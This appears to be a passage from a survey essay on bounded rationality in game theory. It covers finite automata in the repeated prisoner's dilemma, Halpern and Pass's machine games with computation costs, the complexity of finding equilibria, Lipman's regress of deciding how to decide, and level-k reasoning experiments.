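2. In the repeating part of the game, a machine does not use the same state twice within one cycle. If it did, the opponent could skip part of the cycle and get the same average with a smaller machine.
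3. The players change their actions at the same time. Suppose player 1 switches from cooperating to defecting while player 2 cooperates in both rounds. Player 2 is then using two states for one action, just to keep count. He could merge them and let player 1's switch tell him when to move on.

Since each player has only two actions, the players must therefore either choose the same action in every round of the repeating part or choose opposite actions in every round. For example, alternating between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only player 1 defects would give average payoffs of 3½ and 1½. The folk theorem allows this, since both averages exceed 1, but step 3 excludes it.

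Rubinstein and Abreu call the change a "striking discontinuity", because a penalty too small to outweigh any difference in payoff removes most of the equilibria. Rubinstein compares the change to the way institutions and human abilities decay when nobody uses them.

The result also depends on players choosing a single machine instead of randomizing. Hernández and Solan let players randomize and subtracted a small positive amount from a player's payoff for each state in their machine. As that amount approaches zero, the folk theorem holds again. In their equilibrium, the machines first play out the punishment, so the punishment states are used, and then go through a long sequence of otherwise pointless moves. The regular cycle reuses some of the states from that sequence. An opponent could exploit this if she knew which ones, but the larger machine needed to find out would reduce her payoff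 by more than she would gain.

### Is the number of states a good measure?

The number of states is an odd measure of difficulty. An automaton needs 100 states to count to 100, but seven bits of memory can represent 128 states, so a limit of 99 states amounts to less than seven bits. Anyone with pencil and paper can store more than that. This objection applies less to Neyman's theorem, because it covers machines that can count, but the theorem still requires the memory in bits to be small compared with the number of rounds. A player who can write down all her opponent's moves stores one bit per round, so over T rounds she has 2ᵀ states, which is enough to restore constant defection. In a ten-round experiment that takes only ten bits, so limited memory is unlikely to be why people cooperate there.

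The equilibria in Neyman's theorem are also hard to believe as descriptions of behavior. Players have to know each other's size limits and adjust the passwords to them, and in the sketch above they choose among a billion passwords. Halpern and Pass instead obtain cooperation from plain tit for tat by reducing players' payoffs when they use memory. Neyman does not claim that his approach is better than others. He favors it because it explains cooperation while players still strictly maximize their payoffs, and because some restriction on strategies is reasonable in any case. The number of strategies in the 100-round game has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books, and most of the strategies are far too complicated to write down.

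Rubinstein called his own measure "very naive". It ignores how complicated the rules for moving between states are, and he explicitly set aside the cost of working out which machine is best, which can be harder than running it. He defends such models by arguing that economic theory consists of stories that clarify concepts, and that every model, including those with perfectly rational players, needs very special assumptions. By that standard, the result that players drop punishment states is a success, because it isolates a reason why unused threats might disappear. Shoham (2008) admires the connection with computer science but considers automata "a fairly narrow interpretation" of bounded rationality. He suggests that it may be more useful to start with players who reason very little and add abilities as needed.

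Neyman and Rubinstein both limit the machine but not the knowledge of the player who chooses it. She knows the outcome of every possible pairing of machines and has the same information partition as in the standard model. This fits some real cases, such as a company that spends months working out a policy its sales staff must then apply from memory. A size limit is a reasonable way to represent how much the staff can remember, but it does not represent the difficulty of working out the policy. In the primality bet, a size limit could prevent every available machine from classifying long numbers correctly, but the player choosing among those machines would still know which numbers are prime.

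## What happens when players pay for computation?

Halpern and Pass's machine games charge players for computation but don't limit how much they do. Rubinstein also charged players for their machines, but his charge depended only on the number of states. In a machine game the charge can also depend on the input, so it can be higher for testing a forty-digit number than for testing the number 15. A player in the primality bet therefore has a reason to pass on long numbers, but only if she chooses her program before she sees the number.

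### The parts of a machine game

A Bayesian machine game replaces the strategies of an ordinary Bayesian game with programs and adds a measure of their complexity. It has the following parts:

- **Types.** Each player's type is a string of 0s and 1s, which her program receives as input. Chance has a type too, for facts that no player sees. All the types come from a commonly known probability distribution.
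- **Programs.** Each player chooses from a set of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory. A program may toss coins. It reads its input and prints an action.
- **Complexity functions.** Player i's complexity function assigns a whole number to each combination of a program, an input and the coin tosses the program used. The number can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program, or the effort of giving up a familiar program for a new one.
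- **Utility functions.** Player i's payoff is uᵢ(t, a, c), where t lists everyone's types, a their actions and c the complexities of their programs.

The utility function determines how much a given complexity lowers a player's utility. It includes the other players' complexities because a player sometimes needs to be faster than they are. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, give the example of the quiz show *Jeopardy*, where a contestant who thinks for longer is more likely to be right but may lose the chance to answer.

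Let Uᵢ(M₁, …, Mₘ) be player i's expected payoff when the players use programs M₁ to Mₘ, averaged over types and coin tosses. The programs are a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every program M′ that she could use instead,

Uᵢ(M₁, …, Mᵢ, …, Mₘ) ≥ Uᵢ(M₁, …, M′, …, Mₘ).

This is the usual definition with programs in place of strategies, but several familiar results no longer hold.

### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

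John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if players may randomize. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass give complexity 1 to programs that always play the same move and complexity 2 to programs that randomize. When they subtract the complexity from the payoff, the game has no equilibrium.

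This is because a randomizing program's average winnings are a weighted average of what the three fixed moves would win against the same opponent. The best fixed move wins at least as much and carries a charge 1 lower, so nobody randomizes in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one is not winning and could win by switching. The same argument works for any extra charge on randomizing, however small.

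It also works if coin tosses cost no more than other steps and the first 10,000 steps of every program are free. A program that always stops within T tosses has 2ᵀ equally likely sequences to divide among three moves. Since 2ᵀ is not divisible by 3, the program cannot give each move a probability of exactly 1/3. A program can produce exact thirds by tossing a coin twice, assigning a different move to each of three of the four results and starting again on the fourth. But this might take more than 10,000 steps, so its expected cost is positive and some fixed move is better. If a player settles for approximate thirds, her opponent has a fixed move that beats her on average, and she could at least break even with a fixed move of her own.

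In practice the approximation is extremely good. Suppose both players toss the coin up to 10,000 times, within the free steps, and play rock if they still have no result. A player who switches to always playing paper gains 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per game. Game theorists call this an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. Halpern and Pass point out that it becomes an exact equilibrium if changing programs costs slightly more than ε.

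Any combination of strategies that programs can carry out becomes an equilibrium if the modeler sets the cost of all other programs high enough. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this and reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not the best, because changing takes effort. That is plausible, but a machine game then explains someone's behavior only if there is separate evidence of what the alternatives cost her.

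### When randomizing is free

An equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many types, the players randomize over a finite list of deterministic programs, and a player pays only for the program she draws. The game must also be computable, meaning that programs can calculate its probabilities and payoffs to any accuracy. Halpern and Pass prove this in three steps:

1. They treat each program on the list as a single strategy. Its expected payoff against the others, with costs subtracted, is just a number, so Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium in which players choose programs at random.
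2. The probabilities in that equilibrium might be numbers that no program can calculate. However, the conditions for an equilibrium are a finite set of polynomial inequalities. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg, such inequalities have a computable solution if they have any solution at all and their coefficients are computable.
3. A program can then make the draw. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the probabilities, and generates a random binary fraction digit by digit until it is clear which segment the fraction falls in.

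The last step has to be free because it has no time limit. In rock-paper-scissors, it removes the difficulty of playing each move with probability exactly one third, so the usual equilibrium returns.

Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, use a simpler model that attaches a cost to each strategy and also leaves randomizing free. They extend the min-max theorem for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, to games with such costs. These games are no longer zero-sum, because both players can lose by choosing costly strategies. But player 2's cost does not depend on what player 1 does, so adding it to player 1's payoff leaves player 1's best choices unchanged. If we also add player 1's cost to player 2's payoff, the game is zero-sum again. The paper also shows that simple learning procedures converge to equilibrium in these games, which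 supports the view that players of such games could find good strategies through experience.

### Telling a mediator everything

Economists who design auctions and voting rules rely on the revelation principle. Suppose players reach an equilibrium by sending complicated messages to a trusted mediator. According to the principle, another mediator could achieve the same result by asking the players for their types, working out what each would have sent and done, and telling them what to do. It would be an equilibrium for the players to report truthfully and obey. A designer can therefore consider only schemes in which players report their types.

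The principle fails when sending a full report lowers the players' payoffs too much. In Halpern and Pass's example, two players each receive a string of n bits. The strings are either identical or agree in at most k places, where k is much smaller than n. The players must say whether their strings are identical. They earn 1 if they answer correctly and have sent fewer than k + 2 bits, and 0 otherwise.

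With n = 1,000 and k = 10, each player can send her first 11 bits to a mediator, who tells them whether the two messages match. If the strings differ, they agree in at most 10 places, so at least one of the 11 bits differs. The players always answer correctly and earn the maximum, so this is an equilibrium. A player who reports her whole type sends 1,000 bits and earns nothing with any mediator, so she would do better to send nothing and guess.

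In this example, communication is costly rather than calculation. But the standard argument for the principle has a gap whenever either is costly, because it assumes that players can report everything they know at no cost.

### Tit for tat with a charge for memory

In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, Halpern and Pass get cooperation from tit for tat, without Neyman's passwords, by charging α for any program that uses memory. Tit for tat escapes the charge because each program receives the opponent's previous move as an input before it acts. (The automaton version needed a second state to store that move.)

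In their game, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays −3. If only one player defects, she gets 5 and the other gets −5. Later rounds count for less: the payoff from round m is multiplied by δᵐ, where the discount factor δ lies between 0.5 and 1. The game has N rounds, with N greater than 2. Tit for tat against itself is then an equilibrium whenever

α ≥ 2δᴺ.

Suppose your opponent plays tit for tat. Defecting only in the last round gains you 2 points, which are worth 2δᴺ after discounting. But your program needs memory to count the rounds, and using memory lowers your payoff by α. If α is at least 2δᴺ, you gain nothing overall. Other programs with memory do no better, since defecting only in the last round is the best possible reply to tit for tat.

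A program without memory can defect in the last round only by defecting at random after the opponent cooperates. It is then at least as likely to defect for the first time in round N − 1 as in round N, because reaching round N without defecting means cooperating once more. A first defection in round N − 1 gains 2δᴺ⁻¹ but loses at least 6δᴺ when the opponent retaliates. Adding the gain from a first defection in round N gives

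2δᴺ + 2δᴺ⁻¹ − 6δᴺ = 2δᴺ⁻¹(1 − 2δ),

which is negative when δ exceeds 0.5. A first defection before round N − 1 also loses more than it gains.

With δ = 0.9 and 50 rounds, the charge has to be only about 0.0103, which is less than 0.05 percent of the roughly 26.9 points each player gets from full cooperation. In a ten-round game, it has to be about 0.70, or 4 percent of the 17.6 points available.

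The charge can be small only because future payoffs are discounted. Without discounting, the last-round gain is 2 points however long the game is, so the charge would have to be at least 2. The result also requires that noticing and copying the opponent's move carry no charge. If it did, a player facing tit for tat would do better by always cooperating, and the equilibrium would fail as it does in Rubinstein's model. As in Neyman's model, constant defection by both players remains an equilibrium. The advantage over Neyman's account is simplicity, since people can easily follow tit for tat and could plausibly find keeping count a nuisance.

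Even if using memory lowers only one player's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which that player plays tit for tat and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by showing players a counter with the number of rounds left, similar to the lap counters competitive swimmers use. If the players' behavior changed, this could be a sign that remembering the round number takes mental effort. The test would not be conclusive, because a counter also draws attention to the end of the game, which might change how people play even if counting is effortless.

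### Before or after seeing the number

Halpern and Pass also turn the primality bet into a machine game. The bet pays 2 for a right answer, −1,000 for a wrong one and 1 for passing. The player's input is a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. There are 2⁹⁹ such numbers, each with 101 binary digits, and about one in 35 is prime. Using a program that takes 2 or more units of time reduces the player's payoff by 2, while using a faster one leaves it unchanged. Printing a fixed answer takes 1 unit, and testing whether the number is prime takes more than 2.

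| Program | Average payoff over all the numbers | Payoff if the number is prime | Payoff if the number is composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Print "composite" | about −27 | −1,000 | 2 |
| Print "prime" | about −971 | 2 | −1,000 |
| Test the number and answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Passing has the highest average payoff, so it is the equilibrium, which matches what Halpern and Pass expect most people to do. But for any particular number, passing does worse than a program that just prints the right answer, "prime" or "composite". That program earns 2, with nothing deducted for computation because it does no calculation.

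In an ordinary Bayesian game, a strategy that is best on average is also best for every type that has positive probability, since a player could otherwise improve it by changing her action for one type alone. This may not hold in a machine game, because a program that says "prime" for one number and passes on the rest must spend time checking which number it has received.

The player therefore passes only because she has to choose her program before she sees the number. If she could choose afterward, she would pick the program that prints the right answer and collect $2, as in the standard model. The difficult part would be choosing that program, and the model deducts nothing for the choice. Halpern and Pass say this assumes she has enough experience with the game to know whether the number is prime.

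One way to drop the assumption is to let chance's type determine whether the right answer for a given number is "prime" or "composite". If the player gives "prime" a probability of 1/35, passing is best even after she has seen the number. But arithmetic already determines which answer is right, so the model includes a possibility that is mathematically false.

A complexity function that counts only running time may not be enough either. A program could store the answer for every number in the range in its internal states, and give the answer as soon as it has read the number. The obvious version of this program has about 2¹⁰⁰ states, so nobody could build it. To exclude it, the complexity function has to count program size as well as running time.

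The equilibrium can also change when computers improve. Passing is best only while testing costs more than 1, so a computer that cut the cost by more than half would make testing worthwhile. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass (2008) define a computationally robust equilibrium as one that survives every improvement in computing speed up to a stated limit.

All these results assume, as Halpern and Pass state openly, that the game, including the cost of every program, is common knowledge and that choosing the best program has no cost. How long a program runs on a given input is a mathematical fact, so players in a standard model of knowledge would know it anyway. Halpern and Pass can make players uncertain about costs by letting complexity depend on chance's type. The players must then assign probabilities to statements like "this program will stop within 10,000 steps",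 and calculating those probabilities could itself be costly.

### What a program's states record

So far, players have chosen a program once and kept it. In a 2019 paper, Halpern and Pass ask whether a player would still want her program partway through its run. Game theorists ask a similar question about ordinary games with several moves. In a sequential equilibrium, a concept David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced, each player's strategy must be best given her beliefs at every point where she might have to move, including points the players never reach in equilibrium.

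In a standard game with several moves, the modeler specifies what each player can tell apart at each point. In a machine game, what a player can tell apart depends on the program she chooses. Each internal state of the program has an information set, which consists of all the histories of play and computation that could have led to that state. If two different inputs lead to the same state, the player cannot tell them apart. Choosing a program therefore also means choosing what she will know, and she may rationally choose to forget if using memory lowers her payoff enough. The rules of the game still limit what she can know, since no program can record what it cannot observe.

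Halpern and Pass illustrate the problem of reconsidering with an example in which a player receives input 0 or 1 with equal probability. She can choose a simple program, which responds only to input 1, or a fuller one, which responds to both. She gets 3 for a correct response to input 0, 4 for a correct response to input 1, and 2 for printing nothing. Running the fuller program subtracts 0.75 from her payoff whichever input arrives, while running the simple one subtracts nothing.

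| Program | Payoff on input 0 | Payoff on input 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Fuller | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

Before the input arrives, the player does better with the simple program. Once the program has read a 0, she would prefer the fuller one, because the utility she would have lost by running it on input 1 no longer matters to her.

Halpern and Pass define two kinds of sequential equilibrium for this problem. In an interim equilibrium, a player may switch at any state to any program consistent with what has already happened, so the simple program does not qualify. In an *ex ante* equilibrium, she may consider only changes that leave the cost unchanged on histories that never reach that state. The fuller program would raise the cost on input 1, so she cannot consider switching to it, and the simple program qualifies.

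The conflict arises because the player pays for the extra instructions even when the program doesn't use them. If the fuller program cost 0.75 only on input 0, its average payoff would be (2.25 + 4)/2 = 3.125, and she would choose it from the start. The two definitions agree whenever changing what a program does after a certain state does not affect its cost on histories that never reach that state. Running time and memory use meet this condition, but the total number of states meets it only if the player is limited to reprogramming the states she already has. Halpern and Pass compare the states to hardware, which a player cannot replace in the middle of a calculation.

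If players' payoffs fall with every state they keep, they drop the states they never use, as they did in Rubinstein's model. Halpern and Pass show that every Nash equilibrium is then also an *ex ante* sequential equilibrium. Theorists use sequential equilibrium in ordinary games to rule out threats that nobody would carry out, but here it can fail to do so. Suppose Alice can end a game, which gives her and Bob 1 each, or let Bob choose between 3 each and 0 each. In one Nash equilibrium, Alice ends the game because Bob's strategy is to choose 0 each. Standard sequential equilibrium excludes this pair of strategies because Bob would choose 3 each if he had to move.

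In the machine game, Bob learns about Alice's move from a message that his program doesn't have to read. Suppose the rules treat an empty output from Alice as ending the game, and one from Bob as choosing the outcome that gives both players 0. Both can then use a program that stops immediately. This is a sequential equilibrium even if every state in a program reduces its player's payoff, because Bob's program has no state in which he knows that Alice let him choose and could change his mind. If an empty output meant the opposite actions, the same two programs would give each player 3. Halpern and Pass leave open which way of translating a game into programs is right.

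When the program determines what a player knows, her information depends on computation only through what the program has read and remembered. If her program enters a separate state for the number 8,051, she knows at once that the number is composite, even if the program has not tried to factor it, just like the player who reads that number on a card. Players also do not have to compute their beliefs or the costs of the programs they could switch to. Halpern and Pass think a computational model should be able to charge for this work too, but they write that it is not yet clear how.

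## Who works out which strategy is best?

In the models of Neyman, Rubinstein, and Halpern and Pass, players choose the best machine or program without effort. In equilibrium, a program is best only against the programs the other players have chosen, so each player also has to know what those programs will do.

Real players would have to work out which strategy is best. But no program can predict every other program, and computer scientists strongly suspect that no fast method finds an equilibrium in every game. Deciding when to stop looking also takes thought.

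### Predicting every program

Suppose Alice and Bob play the heads-or-tails game, in which Alice wins if their choices match and Bob wins if they differ. Each submits a program. Both programs receive the texts of both programs as input, and each has to print "heads" or "tails". Alice would always win if she had a program A that correctly predicted what any opponent's program was about to print. Bob can defeat any such program with the following program B:

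1. Run A on the same input that A is about to receive, which is the texts of A and B.
2. Wait for A to print its answer.
3. Print the opposite.

If A prints "heads" or "tails", B prints the other, so A's prediction is wrong. If A runs forever, so does B, and A makes no prediction. Therefore, no program can always stop with a correct prediction. The best reply to a program in this game is to print what it prints, so no program can find a best reply to every opponent either.

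Turing's proof that no program can tell whether any given program will stop uses the same trick. Ken Binmore brought the argument into game theory in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), and Luca Anderlini and David Canning developed it over the next few years. The argument is a serious problem for the "implicit axiom" that Binmore and Shin discuss, because if the players are programs and any program is a possible opponent, no player can replicate every opponent's reasoning.

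The argument still allows a program to predict many opponents, including easy ones like tit for tat. Bob's program also needs slightly more time than Alice's, since it has to run hers and then do something else. If both had to stop within a million steps and Alice's program used nearly all of them, Bob's could not finish in time. Alice's program could then predict, by running it, any program that stops well before the limit.

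Some programs can do well without predicting anything. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a program cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it are in equilibrium, because if a player submits anything else, the opponent's program defects and the player gets at most 1 instead of 3. Shoham mentions the more general result that games between programs can have outcomes like those of the folk theorem for repeated games. Comparing texts is easy, but the players need to agree on exactly the same text beforehand, since an extra space in one copy would make both programs defect.

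### Searching for an equilibrium

Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium gives no practical way of finding one. Suppose two players have 30 strategies each. If we knew which strategies each player uses with positive probability, we could find the probabilities by solving linear equations. But each player has about a billion possible sets of strategies, so there are about 10¹⁸ pairs to try.

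Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by proving that it is NP-hard. A fast method for solving an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning, that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The usual proofs rely on questions whose answer might be no, so they don't apply to finding an equilibrium, which every finite game has. As Shoham explains, researchers proposed a separate class, PPAD, for problems whose solutions are known to exist.

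A typical PPAD problem involves a network of one-way streets. Each junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out, so the streets form loops and lines with two ends. We start at one end of a line and have to find another end. There must be one, since a line in a finite network can't go on forever. But we have no map, only a short program that gives the neighbors of any junction we choose. With 2¹⁰⁰ junctions, following the line could take longer than the age of the universe.

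A problem in this class is PPAD-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with three or more players. (Their result concerns close approximations, since the exact probabilities can be irrational numbers.) Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two players in 2006. One can turn any network of this kind into a game whose equilibria reveal the end of a line. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but every known algorithm takes exponentially long in the worst case. Finding an equilibrium with particular properties, such as the highest total payoff, is NP-hard.

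A player who already knows what her opponents will do only has to find a best reply. This is easy against a single automaton, because she can work out the best action for each of its states. But against ten opponents with ten states each, there are 10¹⁰ combinations of states to consider. Itzhak Gilboa showed that finding a best reply is NP-hard if the number of opponents can grow. Ben-Porath showed that it can also be hard against one opponent who chooses a machine at random.

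For example, suppose the opponent in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma draws one of 400 machines at random. Every machine cooperates for the first 100 rounds, whatever the player does, and checks whether her moves meet its own condition, such as "she cooperated in round 3, or defected in round 41, or cooperated in round 77". After that, it cooperates forever if she met the condition and defects forever if she did not. She can't learn which machine she faces until the first 100 rounds are over, so her moves in those rounds should meet as many of the 400 conditions as possible. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose those moves, and finding the best one is a standard NP-hard problem, although each machine needs only about 200 states. Players also choose their machines at random in Neyman's cooperative equilibria, so this difficulty matters for his model too.

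These results concern the worst case, and many games are much easier to solve. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, quickly finds equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. Shoham reports experiments in which a fairly simple search found equilibria much faster than more sophisticated algorithms.

Equilibrium played little part in most of the programming contests Shoham describes. Hardly any of the programs in a competition between automated traders used it, and most of the effort in such contests goes into searching, planning and evaluating positions. He mentions a successful poker program as an exception. Later programs that beat professionals at two-player poker also relied on approximate equilibria, but equilibria are easier to compute in two-player zero-sum games like this one.

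### Deciding how to decide

In models where thinking takes effort, people choose poorly because finding a better option would take too much effort. But choosing a good method of looking for an action may be just as hard as choosing the action. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) considers a person who can take either $100 or a bet that pays $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not.

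Suppose someone picked the number so that both answers were equally likely. Each option would then be worth $100 on average. If she tested the number first, she would get $200 half the time and $100 the other half, or $150 on average, so the test would be worth $50 to her.

Now suppose the test costs either $10 or $90, and she thinks these are equally likely. Its expected cost is $50, so it seems no better than guessing. But if she found out the cost first, she would test only when it was $10, and gain $40 half the time. Finding out the cost is therefore worth $20. She might learn it from the computer's manual, but she doesn't know how long the manual would take to read, and working that out would take time too.

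The amounts get smaller here, so stopping fairly soon would be sensible. But to know that the next question isn't worth asking, she needs a rough estimate of what the answer would be worth, and making that estimate may also take effort.

Lipman asks whether a modeler can list all of a player's options when these include every way of thinking further about the options. He treats a player who hasn't worked something out as uncertain about it, and allows her to consider states that are mathematically impossible. The list then grows as follows:

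1. The modeler starts with the player's actions and her first impression of how good each one is.
2. He adds procedures in which she computes something first and then chooses an action, or another computation, depending on the result.
3. She may be uncertain about how well these procedures work or what they cost, so he adds states to represent this.
4. She can now investigate the new uncertainty, so he adds procedures for doing so and goes back to step 3.

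Lipman looks for a point at which nothing new appears. In general, that point does not come after any finite number of rounds, or even after infinitely many. For example, the player might plan to investigate one question from each round in turn, without end. This plan isn't in the list after any finite round, since it uses questions from later rounds. It appears only when all the finite rounds are complete, and then brings new uncertainty of its own.

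Lipman therefore uses transfinite numbers to continue the construction beyond the infinite sequence, and proves that it must eventually stop. Each procedure can produce only a limited number of different histories of computation, and he also limits how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can draw on, though both limits may be infinite. If the sequence is long enough, no procedure can draw on levels throughout its whole length, so there is nothing left to add.

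The modeler, not the player, goes through this sequence. The finished list includes all the player's actions and all her ways of thinking about what to do, along with her impression of each. Lipman argues that the modeler can then assume the player picks whatever seems best to her, since it's hard to see why she would pick anything else.

The proof assumes very little about the player's impressions, except that adding an option doesn't change how she sees the existing ones. The limit on each computation is more important, because if she could compute anything at all about her uncertainty, there would always be more computations than the existing states could describe, and the list would never be complete. Even when the list is complete, no procedure can settle her uncertainty about that procedure.

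The result also leaves out where her impressions come from. Lipman points out that they may depend on how the problem is presented. In a game with 45,000 strategies, a player will probably notice if the strategy in row 2 is always better than the one in row 1. If the better strategy is in row 20,000 instead, she may well miss it and choose the one in row 1. A model without such effects would have to describe how people form impressions, which Lipman leaves as an open problem.

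Lipman solves the regress in a limited sense, because what seems best to a player may be a very poor choice. His theorem doesn't justify Halpern and Pass's assumption that players know the program that really is best. Philosophers have continued to work on the regress, and Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, treats it as one of several paradoxes that need a common solution.

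### Leaving the choice to experience or a designer

Halpern and Pass respond that players may have learned from experience which program is best. Evolution could have the same effect, since successful strategies spread and others die out even if nobody understands why.

However, a learning process is itself a method of finding a strategy. If such a process always brought players to equilibrium in a short time, and a computer could simulate it quickly, the simulation would be a fast way to solve a PPAD-complete problem. Learning may work well in many games, but we should therefore not expect it to work quickly in all of them.

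Learning may also never settle down. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a game with two players and three strategies each in which players who always choose the best reply to their opponent's past behavior can cycle through their strategies forever. Shoham points out that a player who is learning also influences what her opponents learn. She may do better by teaching them to expect certain behavior than by learning what they do, so it's no longer clear what the best way to learn is.

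Evolutionary models need assumptions as well. Lipman notes that theorists have to specify some behavior, such as how people copy one another, to start the process. Selection also works only on strategies that someone already uses, so a better strategy that nobody has tried can't spread.

Alternatively, someone else could choose the program. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed this idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They call a program bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better on average in the environments it will face. The designer settles in advance how much the program will compute in each situation, so the program does not have to work this out itself. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, under which a program need only match the best one when it runs on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor.

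This makes sense when a designer can spend months on a program that will run millions of times. But the designer still has to find the program and decide how long to search for it. In a game, she also has to consider what other designers are doing, since her program will play against theirs. The designers then face the same problems of prediction and equilibrium as the players.

A designer can sometimes write programs for all the players. Halpern and Pass give the example of a cryptographic protocol, a set of rules for communicating securely. The designer might publish the equilibrium program on a web page, where anyone can use it for free. Writing any other program would take work, so small gains from cheating would not be worth it. The players don't have to find the equilibrium themselves, but they need to trust that the designer has found it and that a better program would be hard to write.

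### Taking one more step

People in experiments usually have no designer to work out their strategy and little experience with the game. Many seem to reason in steps. In a game that Rosemarie Nagel made famous in 1995, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, should choose about 33. If she expects them to choose 33, she should choose 22, and so on down to the equilibrium at 0. In Nagel's experiments the average first guess was around 36.

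In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1. The basic theory treats a person's level as a fixed trait, although the level could also depend on the stakes.

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (a 2014 working paper that became a 2016 article), Alaoui and Penta let a player's level of reasoning depend on the effort and benefits of reasoning further. In their game, two players each choose a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player whose number is exactly one below the opponent's gets 20 more tokens. If the numbers are equal, both players get 10 more.

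A player who doesn't think about her opponent would choose 20. If she realizes he might do the same, she should choose 19, which would earn her 39 tokens instead of 30. The best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. The best reply to 11 is also 11, so both players choosing 11 is an equilibrium.

Let v(k) be the value to the player of taking step k, and c(k) the mental cost. She stops after the first k steps for which

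c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

She compares only the next step's cost with its value, because she doesn't yet know what she would discover later. In one version of the model, a step's value is the most she could gain by changing her current choice, across all the opponent's possible choices. If she is about to choose 20, her largest gain comes from switching to 18 when the opponent chooses 19. She would get 38 tokens instead of 20, so the first step is worth 18. If the bonus were 80 tokens, it would be worth 78.

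Suppose the first three steps take effort equivalent to 5, 12 and 40 tokens, and each later step takes only 1 because she has seen the pattern. By the same formula, the second and third steps are worth 18 and 21 tokens with the small bonus, so she stops after two steps and never learns that the rest are easy. With the large bonus, the third step is worth 81, so she takes it and continues to 11.

How far a player can reason limits her choice but doesn't determine it. If she has reasoned as far as 11 but expects her opponent to choose 19, she should still choose 18.

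In the standard model, a player would have known from the start that her opponent might choose 19. Here she discovers it by thinking, which raises the question of how she could value the discovery beforehand. Alaoui and Penta reply that players do not actually compare the value of further thinking with the effort it takes, but only behave as if they did. This avoids the regress because the model describes when people stop thinking and does not require them to work out when to stop.

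They tested the model on 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. They divided the students by subject (math and sciences or humanities) in half the sessions, and by score on a half-hour test of logic and game puzzles in the others. They expected everyone to regard the science students and high scorers as the stronger reasoners. Each student played every condition twice, with a new anonymous opponent each time, and saw no results until the end. Each token was worth five euro cents.

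The students played against their own group and against the other group. In a third condition, a student played against a number that someone in the other group had chosen when playing within that group. The table shows the average choices.

| Student's group | Opponent | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences or high score | Own group | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Sciences or high score | Other group | 17.7 | 17.1 |
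| Sciences or high score | Other group, playing within itself | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low score | Own group | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Humanities or low score | Other group | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Humanities or low score | Other group, playing within itself | 16.9 | 15.5 |

The larger bonus lowered the average in all six rows, as the model predicts, and each difference was statistically significant. This isn't conclusive evidence that the students thought harder, because both players' bonuses went up. A student might have chosen a lower number because she expected her opponent to think harder.

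A larger bonus can also change a player's best choice even if her beliefs stay the same. Suppose she thinks her opponent will choose 20 with probability 0.10, 19 with 0.25, 18 with 0.28, 17 with 0.20, and a lower number otherwise. With the small bonus, her best choice is 18, which earns 25.8 tokens on average, against 24.6 for 17. With the large bonus, 17 earns 41.4 and 18 earns 40.8, so she would move down one number without taking another step of reasoning.

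The model also fits some older results. In an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, two players each claimed an amount between 180 and 300. Both received the lower claim, and the player who claimed more also paid the other a penalty. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whatever the penalty. About 80 percent of players claimed close to 180 when the penalty was 180, but about 80 percent claimed close to 300 when it was 5. Alaoui and Penta argue that a small penalty gives people little reason to think further. By their formula, the first step down from 300 is worth 8 with the small penalty and 358 with the large one.

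### Unable to reason further, or doubtful that others will?

A student who chooses 18 may not have seen the next step in the argument, or she may have followed the whole argument but doubt that her opponent has. In *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) measured how many layers of belief in other people's rationality affect someone's choices.

In her games, the players are arranged in a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. With four players, player 4's payoff depends on their own choice and player 1's. Player 4 has one action that is best whatever player 1 does. In a second version, a different action is best for player 4, and the other three players' payoffs are unchanged.

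A rational player 4 should change her action between the two versions. Player 3 has a reason to change only if he thinks player 4 is rational. Player 2 has a reason only if she also thinks that player 3 thinks player 4 is rational, and player 1 needs one more layer of such beliefs. An experimenter can have the same person play in different positions and see how far along the chain she still changes her action.

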